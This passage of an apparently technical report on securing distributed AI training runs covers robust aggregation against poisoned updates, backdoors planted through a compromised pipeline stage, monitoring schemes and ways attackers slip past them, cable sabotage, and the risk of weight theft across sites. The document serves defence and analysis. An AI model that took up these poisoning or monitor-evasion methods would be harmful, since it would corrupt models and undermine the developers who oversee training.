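An attacker inside a site doesn't face this obstacle, because the site's own equipment puts a valid tag on whatever the site sends, including a false gradient. A *Byzantine site* is one that may send arbitrary updates. The term comes from a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses "Byzantine" for malfunctions and poisoned training data as well as deliberate manipulation.

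### Why averaging fails

Suppose three honest sites send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for one entry of the gradient, and a fourth sends −7:

mean = (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 − 7) ÷ 4 = −1

The three honest sites each send a value of about 1, but the model moves in the opposite direction. The fourth site can produce any mean *m* by sending 4*m* − 3, because the other three values add up to 3.

*Robust aggregation* replaces the mean with a rule that limits the influence of a minority of bad updates. The simplest such rule is the median, which is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if the number of values is even. In this example the median is 0.95, close to the average of the honest updates, 1.0.

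With two sites, the median equals the mean. If one sends 1.0 and the other −7, both rules give −3, and it is impossible to tell from the two numbers alone which is wrong. NVIDIA's test run and Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Atlanta each involve two sites, so robust aggregation between sites would not protect either. Adding a third site gives the uncompromised sites a majority, provided the attacker controls only one of the three.

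### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

A real update has billions of entries. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each entry separately. For each entry, the *trimmed mean* discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

*Krum* compares whole updates and selects one by its closeness to its neighbors, as *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) puts it. With *n* sites, of which at most *f* are Byzantine, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbors. It keeps the update with the smallest total. With five sites and one attacker, it looks at two neighbors:

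| Update | Two smallest squared distances | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| −7 | 62.41 + 64.00 | 126.41 |

Krum keeps 1.0. The median is also 1.0, and so is the trimmed mean if it drops one value at each end. The average of the honest sites' values is 1.075, so all three rules provide protection but lose some of what the honest site at 1.3 contributed.

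All these rules need an honest majority. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* that the problem has no general solution if most participants are Byzantine. On the open internet, one person might pose as many participants. A developer knows how many sites it has, but it can't assume they will fail independently, because a flaw in software they all use could let an attacker compromise a majority of them at once.

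Even with a majority, there is a limit to how good a rule can be. Researchers describe a rule's quality with a number κ:

squared error of the result ≤ κ × variance of the honest updates

If *b* of *n* participants are Byzantine, no rule can have a κ below *b* ÷ (*n* − 2*b*), according to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026). The limit is 1/8 for one bad site in ten, 1/2 for one in four and 1 for one in three. In the two-site problem, where one of the two sites is bad, the formula divides by zero.

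The formula also shows that the rules work best when honest sites send similar updates. If the sites train on different kinds of data, part of the error remains however long the run continues, and Shi and colleagues proved that this part grows in proportion to the differences. Malinovsky and colleagues trained an image classifier with 25 participants, eight of them Byzantine. It reached 90.1% accuracy when the honest participants had similar mixes of images, but only 69.1% when their mixes were very different.

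Honest differences between sites' data can sometimes look exactly like an attack. *Vision Paper* (2026) gives the example of a community that distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. A developer that owns all the sites can avoid most of this problem by giving each site a random share of the same data.

When honest participants' data differ a lot, robust rules can do worse than averaging. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of ten participants images of a single handwritten digit, and one participant mislabeled its images. A plain weighted average clearly beat five robust rules in one of the two network layouts they tried. However, the attacker was weak, because it followed the protocol and lied only about the labels.

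Robust aggregation also requires access to each site's individual update, so the sites can't pass running sums around a ring or hide their updates with secure aggregation. Whoever does the aggregation must be honest too. In Decoupled DiLoCo, for example, an attacker who controls the syncer can write whatever weights they want.

### Attacks that look normal

A careful attacker sends false values that are harder to spot than −7. The 2019 paper *A Little Is Enough* introduced an attack whose false values stay within the normal variation among honest updates. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) cites it as evidence that a robust rule alone does not make training provably safe.

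Suppose five honest sites send −0.10, −0.04, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.14, which average 0.02. Two attackers both send −0.05, which is less extreme than one of the honest values. The median of all seven is −0.04. The trimmed mean, which drops two values at each end, is about −0.02. Krum chooses −0.05, the attackers' value, because two identical updates are each other's nearest neighbors. All three results are negative, while the honest average is positive. The plain mean of all seven is 0, so averaging does less harm here than the three defenses.

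Malinovsky and colleagues found something similar when they compared averaging with a robust rule based on the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Against mild attacks, averaging did at least as well as the robust rule in all twelve comparisons. They then let the attacker query the robust rule and choose the most damaging of four forged messages. Under this attack, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 36.5% with the robust rule and from 88.7% to 10.0% with averaging, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

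The number of weights gives such attacks more room. If attackers shift every entry of an update by 0.01, the length of the whole shift is

0.01 × √(number of weights)

which is 0.02 for four weights and about 5,800 for 340 billion. The honest updates also contain a lot of noise, but it points in a different direction at each site, so little of it lies along any one direction. The attackers can coordinate all their small shifts along the same one. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, therefore call the median, trimmed mean and geometric median "weak" rules, because their worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of weights.

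### Faster filters for long updates

"Strong" rules have an error limit that does not depend on the number of weights. The usual method finds the direction in which the updates differ most, removes the outliers along that direction, and repeats. The computation this required used to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of weights, which is impractical for a large model.

RandEigen, Lee and colleagues' method, first reduces each update to a much shorter random summary that roughly preserves the distances between updates. It searches these summaries for the direction that reveals altered updates, and removes updates until removing more no longer reduces the spread. The computation it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of weights.

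The largest model tested was BERT, with about 134 million weights, which 20 participants fine-tuned to judge whether a text was positive or negative. Four of the 20 used HiDRA, an attack designed to beat strong rules. The model reached 92.7% accuracy with RandEigen, compared with 44.8% with no defense and less than 48% with practical versions of two older strong rules. RandEigen took about 1.7 seconds per step, and the older rules took about 37. When nobody attacked, RandEigen lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

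These times are a poor guide to bigger models. RandEigen took slightly longer (2.1 to 2.8 seconds) on image models with about 262,000 weights and 100 participants than on BERT, which has some 500 times as many weights. The mathematical guarantee is also little use to a developer with a handful of sites, since it assumes that at most one participant in twelve is Byzantine, and one bad site out of eight exceeds that share. In practice the filter kept working with up to a third of participants malicious, but it had 20 or more updates to compare.

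### Using past updates

Honest noise partly cancels over time, while a steady push in one direction does not. Many defenses therefore compare running averages instead of single gradients:

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × new gradient

A smaller α gives more weight to past gradients. Malinovsky and colleagues tested different values with 5 of 25 participants attacking. Accuracy was 73.4% without averaging over time, 82.7% with α at 0.3, and 51.0% with α at 0.03. The drop at 0.03 was probably because old gradients no longer suited the current model.

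An update in DiLoCo already adds up many local steps, which should have a similar smoothing effect. But models trained separately at different sites diverge even when no site is compromised. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) leaves extending its method to several local steps for future work, so its results do not transfer directly to low-communication training.

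Past values matter even more in pipeline parallelism, where there may be no set of comparable gradients to vote on. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) puts trusted checking machines between the pipeline's stages. Each machine keeps a running average of the signals that pass through it and flags a worker whose signals differ too much from that average. In one test with delayed signals, every worker the machines flagged was an attacker. When they compared signals only with the current step's average, 77% of the workers they flagged were honest.

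The method works only if several workers do the same stage's work, most of them are honest, and the first 1,000 steps are free of attacks so that the checkers can learn what is normal.

### Compression and redundant computation

Sites that send less data are harder to check. Gupta and colleagues had every participant send the same randomly chosen part of its gradient, and the server kept a running average for each participant. With one or three attackers alongside ten honest participants, an image model with 11 million weights reached over 70% accuracy, compared with about 44% for the best earlier method. On a tiny model with 12,000 weights, when each message contained 30% of the gradient, their method reached the same accuracy as the earlier one while sending 89% fewer numbers.

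But their analysis shows that compression and attacks can make each other worse. In the experiments, an additional attacker slowed training more when the participants sent a smaller share of the gradient. Reducing updates from 16 bits to 4 is a different kind of compression, so its effect on robustness needs a separate test.

Participants can also repeat part of each other's work. DRACO, a method from 2018, removes the influence of attackers completely, but with 20 attackers among 100 machines, every machine has to compute 41 gradients instead of one. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) came very close to DRACO's result with 20 gradients per machine, in a simulated regression with 100 weights. Each machine averages its 20 gradients before sending them, which makes the honest messages more alike and the false ones easier to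 filter out. No developer would do 20 times the computation in a frontier run, but the simulation also showed some benefit from less repetition.

### How far the tests are from frontier training

| Test | Model | Attackers | Result under attack | Cost of defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | BERT, 134 million weights | 4 of 20 | 92.7% accuracy | 1.7 seconds per step |
| Gupta and colleagues | image model, 11 million | 1 or 3, with 10 honest | over 70% accuracy | more rounds when compressed |
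| Li and colleagues | regression, 100 | 20 of 100 | close to DRACO | 20 times the computation |
| Malinovsky and colleagues | language model, 38 million | 2 of 9 | perplexity per byte 1.94, normally 1.88 | running averages |
| Dolatabadi and colleagues | language model, 4 billion | 3 of 8 per stage | loss 3.71, normally 3.67 | trusted checking machines |

The test with the 4-billion-weight model comes closest to real pre-training, but it ran for only 5,000 steps with 96 passages in each batch. If the passages had 1,024 tokens, as in the team's smaller model, the run covered about half a billion tokens. Llama 3 405B processed that many tokens in about 30 training steps at its largest batch size. Other tests start from a pre-trained model. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026), for instance, uses one with 1.2 billion weights to sort texts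 into topics, on a workstation with one GPU.

The attackers in these tests also follow a script. Malinovsky and colleagues describe their experiments as checks of a mechanism on simulated workers, not as a security guarantee for real systems.

### Damage that shows and damage that doesn't

Any developer who watches the loss would notice crude sabotage, even without a special defense. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion weights and had a quarter of the workers send zeros in place of intermediate results. The final loss was 11.8, compared with 3.8 normally. A model that guessed at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would also score 11.8. With the checking machines switched on, the attackers were banned after six or seven steps and the loss was normal.

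Slow degradation is harder to recognize. When the malicious workers reversed the sign of 1% of the numbers in the error signals, the checkers caught nobody, and the loss ended at 3.99 instead of 3.82, which makes perplexity about 19% higher. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider the damage from undetected attacks limited, and it is small compared with a loss of 11.8, but a company would be unhappy with this result from an expensive run. The company might also blame the data or the learning rate, because it would have no undisturbed run for comparison.

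A planted hidden behavior may not show in the loss. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker controlling one pipeline stage of a model with 1 billion weights could plant unsafe behavior that barely affected normal performance. The behavior still worked in about 60% of tests after safety training.

RandEigen did well against some attacks that plant hidden behaviors. In the BERT experiment, one such attack succeeded every time without a defense, while the model's ordinary accuracy stayed at 94%. RandEigen cut the success rate to 6.6% because the malicious gradients stood out from the rest. Lee and colleagues warn that their method does not rule out an attack that reaches its goal while shifting each step only slightly.

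### What an owner of all sites can do

Robust aggregation is designed to assess updates without information about how a participant produced them. A developer that owns every site can find out how each site produced its update, because it has the data, the software and access to the machines.

It can *recompute* part of the work elsewhere. Suppose the developer picks 1% of a site's steps at random, after the site has sent its updates, and repeats them on trusted machines. The chance of catching a site that falsifies *k* steps is

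1 − 0.99ᵏ

or about 10% for 10 false steps, 63% for 100 and 99% for 459. With five-second steps, a site that lies all the time would almost certainly give itself away within 40 minutes. Dolatabadi and colleagues object that random checks can be too slow, since some attacks ruin a model within a few steps, and that repeating everything takes half of all resources. The first objection matters less to an owner who can undo the damage. Random checks are weakest against an attacker who needs only a few false steps, which may be enough to plant a hidden behavior.

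Recomputation also requires reproducible results. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. If a machine rounds to whole numbers, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. Accelerators often add numbers in varying order, so results from two uncompromised machines may differ in the last digits. The developer can fix the order, which usually slows the computation, or tolerate small differences, which could let an attacker make small changes undetected.

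Comparing replicas takes fewer resources. In ordinary data parallelism, all copies of the model should be identical after each step, so the sites can exchange hashes of their weights. A mismatch means that one copy has changed, but the hashes don't expose a false gradient, because every site applies the same one. In DiLoCo, the copies legitimately differ between synchronizations, so hashes are useful only for weights that the sites have just synchronized.

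Operators can test two sites' gradients by occasionally giving both sites the same batch. If the gradients disagree, a trusted third machine can repeat that batch to show which is correct. A median can't do this with only two sites. *Vision Paper* suggests a related defense, in which a few trusted participants define a safe range for updates and the system filters out those that deviate too much. This would make attacks harder, but it can't distinguish an unusual honest update from a carefully altered one.

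*Attestation* checks the machine instead of its results. A protected chip signs a record of the firmware and software that the machine loaded, and the developer compares the record with the approved versions. This can reveal that software was replaced, but it doesn't show that the training data are genuine, and it may miss an attacker who takes over an approved program while it is running.

Finally, the developer can *roll back* to a checkpoint from before the tampering. This discards the training done since that checkpoint, and it works only if the developer knows when the tampering began and has kept a copy of the checkpoint that the compromised site couldn't alter. A hidden behavior that someone discovers after release may have been introduced at any point in the run. Logs of every site's updates would help narrow down when, but at 680 gigabytes per step, few developers would keep them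 all.

For one developer's run, these checks are more useful than a robust aggregation rule between sites, and they work even with two sites. Robust aggregation is still worth adding inside each site, where thousands of machines produce comparable gradients and an honest majority is a more reasonable assumption. In NVIDIA's arrangement, each site sums its machines' gradients before sending anything, so one bad machine corrupts the whole site's total unless the site filters the gradients first.

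### Hardware errors that look like attacks

A faulty chip can produce a wrong number without crashing or reporting an error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. The error happens before the site computes the authentication tag, so the corrupted update arrives with a valid tag, as it would if an attacker controlled the site.

The damage from one wrong bit depends on which bit it is. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, changing the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Changing the sign bit gives −0.5, and changing the last bit gives about 0.504. The exponent error would be obvious at once, but the last-bit error would be indistinguishable from ordinary noise unless the chip kept making it in the same place.

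The same checks therefore catch both faults and attacks, but the developer has to repeat the work on a different chip, because a faulty chip may make the same mistake twice. SENTINEL's penalties also allow for accidents. The checkers ban a worker immediately if its signal exceeds the threshold by a factor of 100, but otherwise only after five violations. They cancel one violation after 100 steps without a new one. An attacker could exploit this by misbehaving rarely.

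A hardware fault usually stays with one chip, so it should reappear when technicians test that chip on its own. False updates are much more suspicious if they come from several healthy machines, all push in the same direction, or stop when someone starts checking. An attacker who expects discovery could imitate a failing chip, so the safest response to any confirmed mismatch is to take the machine out of the run before looking for the cause.

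## Cable cuts and sabotage during a training run

An attacker who cannot read or alter the synchronization traffic can still stop it by cutting the cable, without access to any site. An excavator or a ship's anchor can do the same damage by accident. How much time a run loses depends on the spare routes and on how closely the sites must stay synchronized.

### From the cut to the rejoined site

In the earlier example, two sites use data parallelism and exchange 680 gigabytes at 5.4 Tbps during one second of each five-second step. They compute for the other four seconds. Suppose an excavator cuts the cable during one of the exchanges.

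When a cable is cut, the receivers at both ends stop detecting light within milliseconds, and the routers look for another path. Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026) emulated training between two data centers in *ScaleAcross*. They point out that ordinary routing protocols can take several seconds to detect a failure and recover. They add a protocol in which routers constantly exchange short messages, so they can detect a failure within milliseconds when the messages stop arriving. If another route has enough free capacity, the machines resend the lost packets and the run loses a few seconds at most.

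The remaining routes may not share the load evenly. Training software splits a large gradient among several connections, and routers choose a path for each one with a formula that ignores how much data the connection carries. With four connections and four equally good paths, the chance that each connection gets its own path is about 9%. Inam and colleagues change how the software numbers its connections, which makes them less likely to share a path.

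If no route is left between the data centers, the exchange between their GPUs stalls. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, aborts a stalled exchange after ten minutes by default. The operators then have to restart from a checkpoint, so the run also loses the steps completed since that checkpoint.

After a cable cut, the operators can wait for the repair or continue at one site. With data parallelism, either site can process the whole batch alone at eight seconds per step, or about 63% of the normal speed, while the other site does different work. With pipeline parallelism, neither site can continue right away, because each has only some of the model's layers.

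A backup route can be so slow that one site would train faster alone. With a tenth of the normal bandwidth, each exchange takes ten seconds and each step takes 14, which is slower than one site working alone. In this example, a backup route is useful only if it has more than a quarter of the normal bandwidth, or more than an eighth if the software can exchange data while it computes.

The two sites could also keep training separately, but after 12 hours each would have taken thousands of steps without exchanging updates. In the DiLoCo run over three supercomputers, exchanging updates every 1,000 steps already produced a worse model than training in a single place. Operators would probably keep one copy and discard the other.

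After the repair, the site that dropped out needs the current weights and optimizer data, about 2 terabytes in all. The transfer takes three seconds at 5.4 Tbps, or 54 minutes at 5 Gbps.

Large runs already have to cope with frequent failures. *RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of more than 400 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours, while it trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 GPUs. The paper also notes that a failed link inside a cluster can stall training or barely matter, depending on its position. If a run spans two sites joined by a single cable, losing that cable will disrupt training, because all the synchronization traffic between the sites depends on it.

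### How Decoupled DiLoCo copes with failures

When one learner drops out, Decoupled DiLoCo lets the others continue. Google's researchers tested this by training real models under randomly generated schedules of chip failures. They used on the order of a thousand physical chips, but the schedules simulated failures in clusters of up to 2.4 million. At one failure per chip per year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips averages one failure every 26 seconds.

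The table shows the share of the cluster's time that went into useful training, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, all chips stop | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Data parallelism, continues without the failed group | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled, 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
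| Decoupled, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Google's announcement, written by Douillard, compares 88% with 27%. For a developer whose software can already continue without failed chips, the fairer comparison is 88% with 58%, which is a smaller improvement.

The failures hardly affected the finished model's benchmark scores. With eight learners and 1.2 million simulated chips, a model with 5 billion weights averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary data parallelism without failures.

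These tests removed chips, but a learner behind a cut cable still works and can keep training while its weights drift away from the others'. The syncer could also be a problem, because the design assumes that its parts stay connected when a learner fails. If each part runs at its learner's site, a cut separates the parts, which the published experiments don't cover.

The effect of a cut also depends on where the learners are. Google's run across the United States had three learners in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Cutting off the West would have removed three of the eight learners, compared with one for the Midwest.

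After a short interruption, a learner catches up through the normal exchange of fragments. After a long one, it requests a complete copy from a healthy learner and stores the updates that arrive in the meantime. The others keep training during the transfer unless it takes longer than 24 steps. With five-second steps, that leaves two minutes to send 2 terabytes, which requires about 136 Gbps. At 5 Gbps, the others would have to pause for most of an hour. A link that is fast enough for low-communication training may therefore be too slow to bring a site back without a long pause.

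### How often cables break

About 150 to 200 faults a year affect the world's undersea telecom cables, according to the International Cable Protection Committee's *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions*. The number has been stable since 2014, even though total cable length has grown from 1 million to about 1.7 million km. Fishing and ships' anchors cause most of the faults. The committee, an industry body, attributes 70 to 80% of faults to accidental human damage, less than 1% to deliberate damage, and the rest to natural hazards and technical failures.

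Few of these faults make the news. Recorded Future's *Submarine Cables Face Increasing Threats Amid Geopolitical Tensions and Limited Repair Capacity* cites a count of 237 publicized incidents from 2015 to 2024, perhaps one in seven faults in that period. Operators usually move the traffic to other cables before customers notice.

The average time before a cable repair begins rose from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 in 2024, according to Sofia Connect's *ITU's submarine cable resilience report puts numbers on a problem*. The underlying study, ITU's *Report of the Working Groups* (2026), attributes the delays to complicated permits, a shortage of repair ships and other operational limits. But repair times vary widely. When two Baltic cables broke in November 2024, crews fixed both within two weeks.

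Damage on land is much more common, but nobody publishes a comparable worldwide count. The Common Ground Alliance, which works to prevent digging accidents in North America, recorded almost 190,000 cases of damage to buried lines of all kinds in 2023. Telecom lines were damaged most often, though many of these were local connections rather than long-distance routes. American telecom associations counted nearly 10,000 cases of theft and vandalism against communications networks in the first half of 2025. Thieves often want copper and cut fiber by mistake.

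A land repair usually takes hours instead of weeks because crews can drive to the break, but large cables take longer. A cable with 1,728 fibers in ribbons of 12 needs 144 splices at each end of the replacement section. If each splice takes five minutes, one crew needs 24 hours for splicing alone, so developers have good reason to reserve several crews and tell them which fibers to join first.

### Suspected and proven sabotage

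The Baltic cases show how hard it is to prove intent. In November 2024, two cables broke within about a day, one between Finland and Germany and the other between Sweden and Lithuania. The suspected cause was the *Yi Peng 3*, a Chinese cargo ship that had dragged its anchor through the area. Swedish accident investigators could not determine whether the crew had lowered the anchor on purpose. In January 2025, the ship *Vezhen* damaged a cable between Latvia and Sweden, but Swedish prosecutors attributed the damage to bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship.

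According to prosecutors, the tanker *Eagle S* dragged an 11-ton anchor for 90 km on 25 December 2024, breaking a power cable and four internet cables. The ship's officers, who were put on trial, blamed a technical fault. The Helsinki court dismissed the case because it found that the right to prosecute belonged to the ship's flag state or the defendants' home countries, so it could not apply Finnish criminal law (The Star, *Finnish court dismisses case against crew in Baltic Sea cable breach trial*, 2025). An appeals court reopened the case in 2026, although the Supreme Court could still overturn that decision (The Maritime Executive, *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court*). The reopening concerned jurisdiction and did not settle whether the officers had acted deliberately.

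On 5 November 2026, a Helsinki court convicted the captain and boatswain of the cargo ship *Fitburg* of aggravated sabotage for damaging two telecom cables on 31 December 2025. This is the strongest finding of deliberate damage. The captain received three and a half years in prison and the boatswain two years and ten months, according to Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable damage* (2026).

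The court found that the *Fitburg* had dragged its anchor chain and part of the anchor for about 130 km, across nine telecom and power cables and a gas pipeline. The anchor was up when the ship left St. Petersburg, and its locking mechanism worked, according to Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026). Perälä (2026), in *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*, adds that the court found the anchor was lowered in Russian waters. The court claimed jurisdiction because the crimes were intentional and had consequences in Finland. It convicted the captain and boatswain, but the conviction does not show that the Russian government ordered their actions.

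Outside the Baltic, the evidence of sabotage is weaker in several cases. In September 2025, cable cuts in the Red Sea near Jeddah slowed internet traffic between Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Microsoft warned of longer delays for Azure traffic passing through the Middle East, and rerouted it. Some observers suspected Yemen's Houthi movement, but the International Cable Protection Committee considered commercial shipping the probable cause. In June 2026, damage to the Syrian state telecom operator's cable to Egypt severely disrupted internet service in Syria. The operator called the damage an "act of sabotage", according to Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*, but the operator's statement alone doesn't prove the cause.

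The Russian exercise near Svalbard in spring 2026 is evidence of preparation for sabotage, if the two anonymous officials described it correctly. British, Norwegian and American forces prevented the vessels from completing it, according to MarineLink. The International Cable Protection Committee believes there has been no verified state sabotage of cables since the Second World War, but it calls this belief anecdotal and doesn't investigate the causes of cable damage.

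Attackers on land have hit several long-distance routes at once. In April 2022, someone cut cables on routes from Paris toward Lyon, Strasbourg and Lille within a few hours. Some cables were cut in two places, which slowed repairs. In July 2024, during the Paris Olympics, vandals cut fiber in several parts of France on the same night. The FBI investigated at least 11 deliberate cuts around San Francisco between July 2014 and June 2015. Investigators said little about who was responsible for these attacks.

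Stronge argues in *Is It Sabotage?* that cutting a few undersea cables is a poor way to send a political signal, because the industry already repairs about 200 a year. This makes sense for the public internet, which has many alternative routes, but it is less reassuring for a training run between two sites with a single link, because one cut can stop the run.

No AI developer has publicly reported that any of these cuts interrupted a training run. Most of the undersea cuts would not have affected the dedicated links that companies have described, because those links are on land. A developer could also keep an interruption secret, so the absence of reports is only weak evidence that ordinary cuts on land have not interrupted training.

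### How much a second route helps

American network engineers have long estimated about 3 cuts a year per 1,000 miles of long-distance cable, or roughly 2 per 1,000 km. At that rate, a route of 1,100 km has 2.2 cuts a year. If each repair takes 12 hours,

downtime = 2.2 × 12 ≈ 26 hours a year

or 0.3% of the time. If a second route of the same length fails independently, both are down together for

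0.003 × 0.003 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.08 hours, or about 5 minutes a year

Undersea cables are cut less often than land cables, but repairs are much slower. *Lessons From SubOptic 2025* (2025), which summarizes a talk by Meta, reports one fault a year for every 4,729 nautical miles, or about 8,800 km. At that rate, an undersea cable of 1,100 km would fail about once in eight years. If the repair takes 50 days to begin, downtime would average 150 hours a year, almost six times as much as on the land route.

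The five-minute figure is valid only if the routes fail independently. Two routes with different owners may still share a duct, a bridge or the trench into a site. The table shows what happens to the two land routes under a few invented assumptions.

| Shared weakness | Both routes down, per year on average |
|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes |
| 20 km in the same duct | 34 minutes |
| An attack on both once in 20 years, 24 hours to repair | 1.3 hours |
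| A bridge that fails once in 50 years, 5 days to restore | 2.5 hours |

The shared duct is less than 2% of the route, but it makes the joint downtime seven times as long. Independent cuts to the two routes would overlap about once in 75 years on average, but an attacker who knows both routes can cut them in the same night. Both routes can also fail together without any cable damage if their amplifier huts share a power supply or their routers run the same faulty software.

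A developer that buys a second route needs detailed maps of both routes and a contract that bars the carrier from moving one next to the other without notice. The maps would also help a saboteur, so few people should have access to them.

Spreading traffic over several routes takes less spare capacity than duplicating the whole link. TeleGeography's *You've Read a Lot on Cable Breaks Lately* describes how most companies do this with undersea cables, and the same approach works on land. Two routes that can each carry the full 5.4 Tbps need 10.8 Tbps of capacity. Four routes of 1.8 Tbps need only 7.2 Tbps, and any three of them can keep the run at full speed. But four separate routes may be harder to find, and two simultaneous cuts would slow the run.

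Low-communication training makes backup connections cheaper, because a developer could buy low-capacity links from several carriers. The developer would still want a faster connection for sites that have to rejoin the run.

### Monitoring and repair

Monitoring can prevent some cuts. On land, acoustic sensing helps if someone can reach the excavator's driver in time. At sea, ship-tracking data can show that a vessel is slowing or crossing cables in an unusual way. The *Fitburg* dragged its chain for several hours, long enough for a warning to protect at least some of the cables ahead. The International Cable Protection Committee thinks naval patrols can help, but only alongside careful route planning, diverse landing points and fast repairs.

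A developer can speed up repairs on land by storing spare cable and amplifier parts along the route and arranging access to private land in advance. For undersea cables, the ITU recommends shared stocks of spare parts, small teams for work in shallow water, and a single government contact for permits. The world also needs 15 replacement repair ships and five additional ones, which would cost about $3 billion, according to a report covered by Marine Technology News.

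Britain wants to jail people who sabotage undersea cables, according to Euronews' *UK wants to jail undersea cable saboteurs. But will tougher laws work?* (2026). Tougher penalties might deter some crews, but probably matter less to a state's own submarine crew. The *Eagle S* case also shows how jurisdiction can delay a trial even when the ship is known.

### Can a cut push traffic onto a weaker route?

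Cutting cables can force traffic onto networks that the attacker controls. Britain did this to Germany in 1914 by cutting its undersea cables. In 1917, British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance, after it had traveled over a cable through Britain.

A training link could have a similar weakness if its backup route is less well protected. For example, MACsec can run from site to site on dark fiber, but it may end at the carrier's router if the backup is a lit service. The backup might also cross another country or use old equipment that nobody has updated because it is rarely used. During a long outage, engineers may be tempted to turn off an encryptor that stops the backup from working.

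A cable cut can also make the traffic more valuable to an eavesdropper, because a site that reconnects after a long outage needs a full checkpoint. An attacker with a tap on a badly protected backup route could cut the main cable, wait for the site to reconnect over the backup, and record the entire model in one transfer. Nobody is publicly known to have tried this against a training run.

Developers can prevent a cable cut from diverting training traffic onto an unencrypted backup route by placing encryptors ahead of the router that chooses the path, so that every route carries the same ciphertext. The encryptors should fail closed, meaning that they block traffic if encryption fails. Developers should also regularly disconnect the main route during planned maintenance and check that the backup works with encryption on.

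## How each added site widens the exposure of the weights

Extra sites can help a training run survive a failure, but they also give a thief more places to steal the weights from. The thief needs only one complete copy, so the weights are no more secure than the least secure site that holds one.

### What a second site adds

In ordinary data parallelism and in DiLoCo, every site has a full copy of the model. Decoupled DiLoCo creates more copies than there are sites. After each step, every learner copies its weights from its accelerators into the memory of the computers that host them, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. The syncer keeps at least one more copy. A run with eight learners therefore has 17 or more copies in working memory, plus the checkpoints that each learner saves.

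Many of these copies are outside the accelerators. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues want weights to be unencrypted only inside an accelerator. The syncer runs on ordinary processors and does arithmetic on the weights, so it doesn't fit that design.

Each site also needs trusted staff. The draft requires two people with the highest internal clearance to be present in the hardened area around the weights. If each person works 40 hours a week, covering every hour takes at least nine people per site, or 45 for five sites, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

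Contractors who maintain power and cooling add to the number of people with access. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights, gives the example of hackers who entered the retailer Target's network through its heating and cooling system. It also describes a data center in Chicago where robbers overpowered a guard and took servers in the fourth break-in there in two years.

The number of links can grow faster than the number of sites. Five sites that all connect directly to each other have ten links with 20 ends. With two encryptors in series at each end, the network has 40 devices that need keys, updates and administrators.

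Finally, the sites have to accept each other's messages, so an intruder at one site has a trusted path to the others. Some training software exchanges not only numbers but also packaged program objects, which can run code on the machine that opens them. Shared administrator accounts offer an even easier path. A developer can limit both risks by accepting only arrays of numbers of the expected size and by using separate accounts at each site. In the 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart recommended radically simpler systems for SL5, because every added component gives attackers something else to try.

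### When splitting the model helps

The table shows how much of the model an intruder could find at one of two sites.

| Arrangement | Kept at each site | Present there during a step |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism with full copies | all weights | all weights |
| Weights sharded across the sites | half | all weights, a few layers at a time |
| Pipeline parallelism | half | half, plus intermediate results |
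| Reinforcement learning with answers generated elsewhere | all weights | all weights |

Sharding the weights across sites protects against someone who steals disks or copies a site's stored files. It does little against an intruder who controls running machines, because each site fetches the missing slices during every step. The intruder can collect the whole model in one step by saving the slices as they arrive.

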